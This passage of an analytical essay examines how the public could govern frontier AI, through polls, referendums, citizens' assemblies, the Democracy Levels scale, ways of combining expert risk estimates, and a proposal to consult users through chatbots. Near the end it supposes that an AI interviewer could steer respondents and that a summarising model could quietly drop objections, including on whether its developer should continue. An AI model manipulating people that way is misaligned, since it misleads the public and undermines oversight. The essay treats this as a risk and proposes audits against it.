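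These comparisons are rough because the polls also differ in date, sample and sponsor. Pollsters could isolate the effect of wording by giving random halves of one sample differently worded questions. But the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters wanted binding standards, human control and a way to stop advanced AI under every framing it tried. Few people in any of these polls wanted developers to go faster.

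The polls do not measure what chance of a catastrophe people would accept. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a third of Americans see a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, but one of them may mean a 2% chance by that and another 50%. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece that accuses AI companies of tyranny, predicts that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it could vote. The polls support its complaint that the public would prefer a different course, but they barely support that prediction.

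### Putting a technology to the vote

Unlike a poll, a referendum lets the public make the decision. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. A little over half voted no. The government obeyed the result, at great expense, and the plant has never operated. But the vote was also partly about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents had a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power.

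Swiss voters took a more cautious approach in 2005, approving a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Parliament has extended it several times since. A time limit suits a technology that people do not yet understand, because the decision comes up again once there is more evidence. But it then matters who makes the next decision, which in Switzerland was parliament rather than the voters.

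No country could hold a referendum on every frontier model, since developers released several in November 2026 alone. Voters could instead decide on a lasting rule, such as whether training above a certain limit should require prior approval from an independent body. They would still face a yes-or-no question written by somebody else, and AI companies could spend heavily on the campaign. A voter also has little reason to study the evidence for weeks, because one vote almost never changes the result.

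### Three assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies try to solve the last problem by having far fewer people study the question in much more depth. Organisers choose members by lot, adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population, and give it time to question experts before it makes recommendations.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a well-documented assembly from French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The universities invited 7,000 randomly chosen residents to answer a survey, and 734 did. Of these, 177 were willing and available to attend for four days. The organisers used a weighted lottery to select 40 of them, balancing age, sex, education and political views.

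The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. Its members heard from AI experts and politicians, then chose five issues from eight groups of concerns, set objectives for each, and voted on the final wording of 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The members summed up their view as "good servant, bad master", and also wanted to limit AI systems' power to make decisions on their own.

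The lottery corrected some of the imbalance among volunteers, but forty people are too few to measure public opinion precisely. Even if the group were perfectly random, its vote would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a 24 to 16 result would not show that most of the population would have reached the same view.

The members' opinion of AI became more favourable during the assembly. They may have learned that some fears were exaggerated, or the speakers may have influenced them. The main expert came from the EPFL AI Center, which helped pay for the assembly, and one proposal is for lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and nothing suggests that anyone misled them. But people new to a subject cannot easily notice what a speaker leaves out, so it would be better if critics of the industry chose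 some of the speakers.

The survey also shows that people's worries are a poor guide to their priorities. Of the respondents, 63% were concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. But when they could choose only two priorities for Swiss policy, about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, while 68% chose protecting personal data.

Two assemblies in 2026 dealt with narrower subjects. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, organisers invited 5,000 people, 376 applied and 78 took part, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026). The participants met on eight days between 17 April and 23 June. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 29 residents spent about 40 hours on recommendations for the county administration's use of AI, as Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026) reports.

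None of the three assemblies was asked to decide whether a company could build or release a frontier model. The Swiss organisers call their results a "working basis" for later debate, so nobody is obliged to act on them. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a national assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*), and a report announced in University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent one for the United Kingdom. A permanent assembly could follow the technology and check whether the government had acted on its earlier advice, but this would not give it the power to decide.

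### From advice to control

Ovadya and colleagues provide a scale for this difference, the Democracy Levels framework. It records how much power an authority, such as a company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the release of a frontier model, the levels would work like this:

| Level | Role of the democratic process | What it would mean for a release |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company decides alone |
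| L1 | Informs | Citizens give advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The citizens' decision takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The company has to follow the decision if it is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a model meets a stated condition |
| L5 | Controls the rules | Democratic institutions also decide when and how such processes take place |

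Most company exercises are at L1. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. It trained a research model on an edited version of these principles and later used one of them in a model it released. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit and accept the principles, and a binding promise to adopt them would have made it L3.

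A process can have a high level without being representative. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, a power Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but its membership is not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative but only advise. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving binding power to a process that leaves its participants uninformed or open to manipulation. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, sees signs of poor preparation in Anthropic's exercise, which produced principles such as "AI should be more convenient".

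Lazar and Pascal explain that advisory exercises are not enough because the organiser chooses the question and the topics on which it wants an answer. The public may therefore help to shape how a chatbot behaves but not decide whether the next one should be built. Siddarth (2025), in *AI + Democracy*, reaches a similar view after running such exercises in 70 countries. She finds public input useful where people's values differ, for example over romantic relationships with AI, but finds that it does little to constrain power because companies take part voluntarily and participants have no leverage over them.

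*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then choose three "constitutions", documents that describe how an AI model should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. This would give the council real power over government purchases, although a developer could give up the contracts and carry on. Companies would also still decide whether to build the models.

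The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, would rather make existing government institutions more democratic than add new forms of participation. One clear advantage of his view is that voters can remove a legislator who makes a bad decision about AI, but not the members of an assembly that has already disbanded. An assembly is easier to defend if an elected parliament gives it a defined task and has to respond publicly to its recommendations.

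### Whether citizens can judge what experts cannot verify

Forty residents of Switzerland will not be able to measure in four days what GPT-5.6 Sol can do if METR cannot. But knowing more does not by itself entitle experts to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A doctor may know the odds of surviving an operation far better than the patient, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

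The regulation of recombinant DNA research offers a precedent. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some experiments planned at Harvard and asked a board of local residents to examine the danger. After months of hearings with scientists on both sides, the board recommended allowing the work with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required, and the council turned its advice into law. The board had to decide which precautions would make an uncertain risk acceptable to the people living nearby, and it could do this without settling the biology.

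Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work similarly. Assemblies would decide what society values and how much risk it will bear, and specialists would diagnose technical incidents. An assembly would also set limits on emergency powers in advance and later review whether officials had kept to them. This timing makes sense because OpenAI restricted Astra within days of its evaluations, while the German assembly needed more than two months. Citizens could have decided in advance how strong the evidence for such restrictions had to be, and judged afterwards whether OpenAI had followed the rule.

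In the earlier formula, experts would estimate p, the probability of harm, and the public would set the threshold that p must not exceed. Most people may welcome this arrangement. In the Swiss survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

The arrangement depends on the public being able to check experts' records and replace them. Rost argues that this kind of control assumes those who govern and those they govern think in broadly similar ways. Citizens can tell when a central bank has failed to control inflation, but they may be unable to tell whether a superintelligence is serving them well. They are therefore better placed to decide whether to build one than to supervise it afterwards.

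### When the experts disagree by orders of magnitude

The division of labour works well when experts roughly agree on p, but for AI catastrophe they do not. Amodei put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the chance of human extinction from AI below 0.01%. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, though they do not describe exactly the same event.

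Suppose both estimates referred to the same danger, LeCun's was taken as 0.01%, and an assembly had set a threshold of 1%. Whether the system could run would then depend on a technical choice about how to combine the two estimates. Their ordinary average is about 12.5%, so the system would have to stay switched off. Their geometric mean, which forecasters often use for numbers of very different sizes, is 0.5%, so the system could run.

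One can also give each expert a weight w. With weight w on the higher estimate, the combined probability is

p = w × 0.25 + (1 − w) × 0.0001

This exceeds 1% when w is above about 0.04, so an assembly that gave Amodei's view even a one-in-20 chance of being right would have to refuse to allow the system. In this case the decision depends less on the threshold than on how much credence each expert deserves, and the experts cannot settle that among themselves.

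Citizens can help to estimate the risk, although the division of labour reserved that task for experts. Like the judges in Eric Johnson's proposal for the collider cases, they can ask who earns money from the system, whose earlier predictions came true, and which arguments survived criticism. Experts, in turn, make value judgements whenever they decide how much evidence is enough, which is known as the problem of inductive risk.

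Officials also have to interpret a threshold before they can apply it to individual models. Suppose an assembly accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe from AI over a decade. If five developers each release four models a year, that limit has to cover 200 models. Divided equally, it allows each model a one-in-two-million risk, which no existing test could confirm. If officials mistakenly applied the one-in-10,000 limit to each model, the total risk could reach about 2%. Somebody also has to decide whether a model that could save many lives should get a larger share of the allowed risk.

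It would be more useful to ask the public what should happen when experts disagree. An assembly could decide, for example, that a model stays restricted if at least a fifth of a publicly appointed panel puts the risk above the threshold. Its members would have to weigh the risk of releasing a dangerous model against the risk of restricting a harmless one, which they could do without knowing which experts were right. The public should make that choice because they would suffer from either mistake.

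### A worldwide assembly as a witness

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) would give a global citizens' assembly the further job of setting the pace of frontier AI development. It compares the race between developers to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. If a company values a shared slowdown twice as much as a lead over its rivals, it should slow down when it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all the others will. With four rivals acting independently, each has to be about 84% likely to slow down for the chance that they all do to reach 50%.

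Each company therefore needs assurance that the others are keeping their word. Landemore and Tang think evaluators hired by the developers cannot provide it alone, especially to a rival government, because the developers also define the risk thresholds. They want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and national governments.

Such an assembly could not inspect a training run, so it would depend on evaluators for the facts. It could make their judgement more credible by choosing the thresholds and questioning the evaluators in public. But the Chinese government might not trust the assembly unless it chose the Chinese members itself, in which case other countries might not trust the assembly.

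### Letting AI companies run the consultation

A worldwide assembly would take years to organise. In August 2026 the same political theorist, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, therefore suggested starting with the companies' own chatbots. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users. The companies' best models could ask them what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. The plan has three stages:

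1. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI, with regional differences left visible.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would feed a final global assembly, ideally combined with referendums.

The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. It would begin at L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, and a company could ignore it with some damage to its reputation.

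The technology for the first stage exists. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Meta came closer to the second stage in 2022, when it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. OpenAI funded ten experiments with public input in 2023. Landemore, who advised on them, says they never came close to what the company's reach could support.

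Landemore admits that users are not a fair sample of humanity. About a quarter of the world's people are not online, and none of the three chatbots is officially available in mainland China. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them away. That is a fair defence of an imperfect first draft, but it is weaker if companies use the draft to justify something irreversible before the excluded people can correct it.

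A deeper problem is that the public would rely on an unverified system to help decide how far to trust such systems. The AI interviewer that chooses follow-up questions could lead people towards an answer, and the model that sorts and summarises the answers could drop an unusual objection, both without stating anything false. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

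Adding participants would not correct bias from the interviewer's phrasing. With 81,000 randomly chosen people, the sampling margin of error would be only about a third of a percentage point. But if the phrasing moved everyone's answers by three points, the result would look precise and still be wrong. The developer would also have an interest in some of the answers, especially those about whether it should be allowed to continue.

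Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, are more hopeful and think better AI could improve public deliberation, which could then guide the development of still better AI. This is possible if people can detect mistakes in each round. Otherwise, a bias in one model could influence the public's instructions for the next and become harder to notice. Citing decades of experience with automation, Lazar and Pascal warn that people who only supervise an automatic process tend to fail at the critical moment.

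Using models from several competing companies, as Landemore suggests, would expose some disagreements, but the models may share biases because developers train them on similar data. The organisers could publish anonymised answers and have people check a random sample against the summary. If the summary misrepresented 1% of all answers, a check of 300 would probably expose the problem, but it would not reveal leading questions. The organisers could detect those by randomly assigning some participants to human interviewers and comparing the results.

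AI is easiest to justify for translation, scheduling and sorting large numbers of comments, where people can check its work. The Swiss assembly discussed AI for four days without using it, which is the safer method for questions about how much authority AI should have. A worldwide consultation could include many such groups as a check on what the chatbots report.
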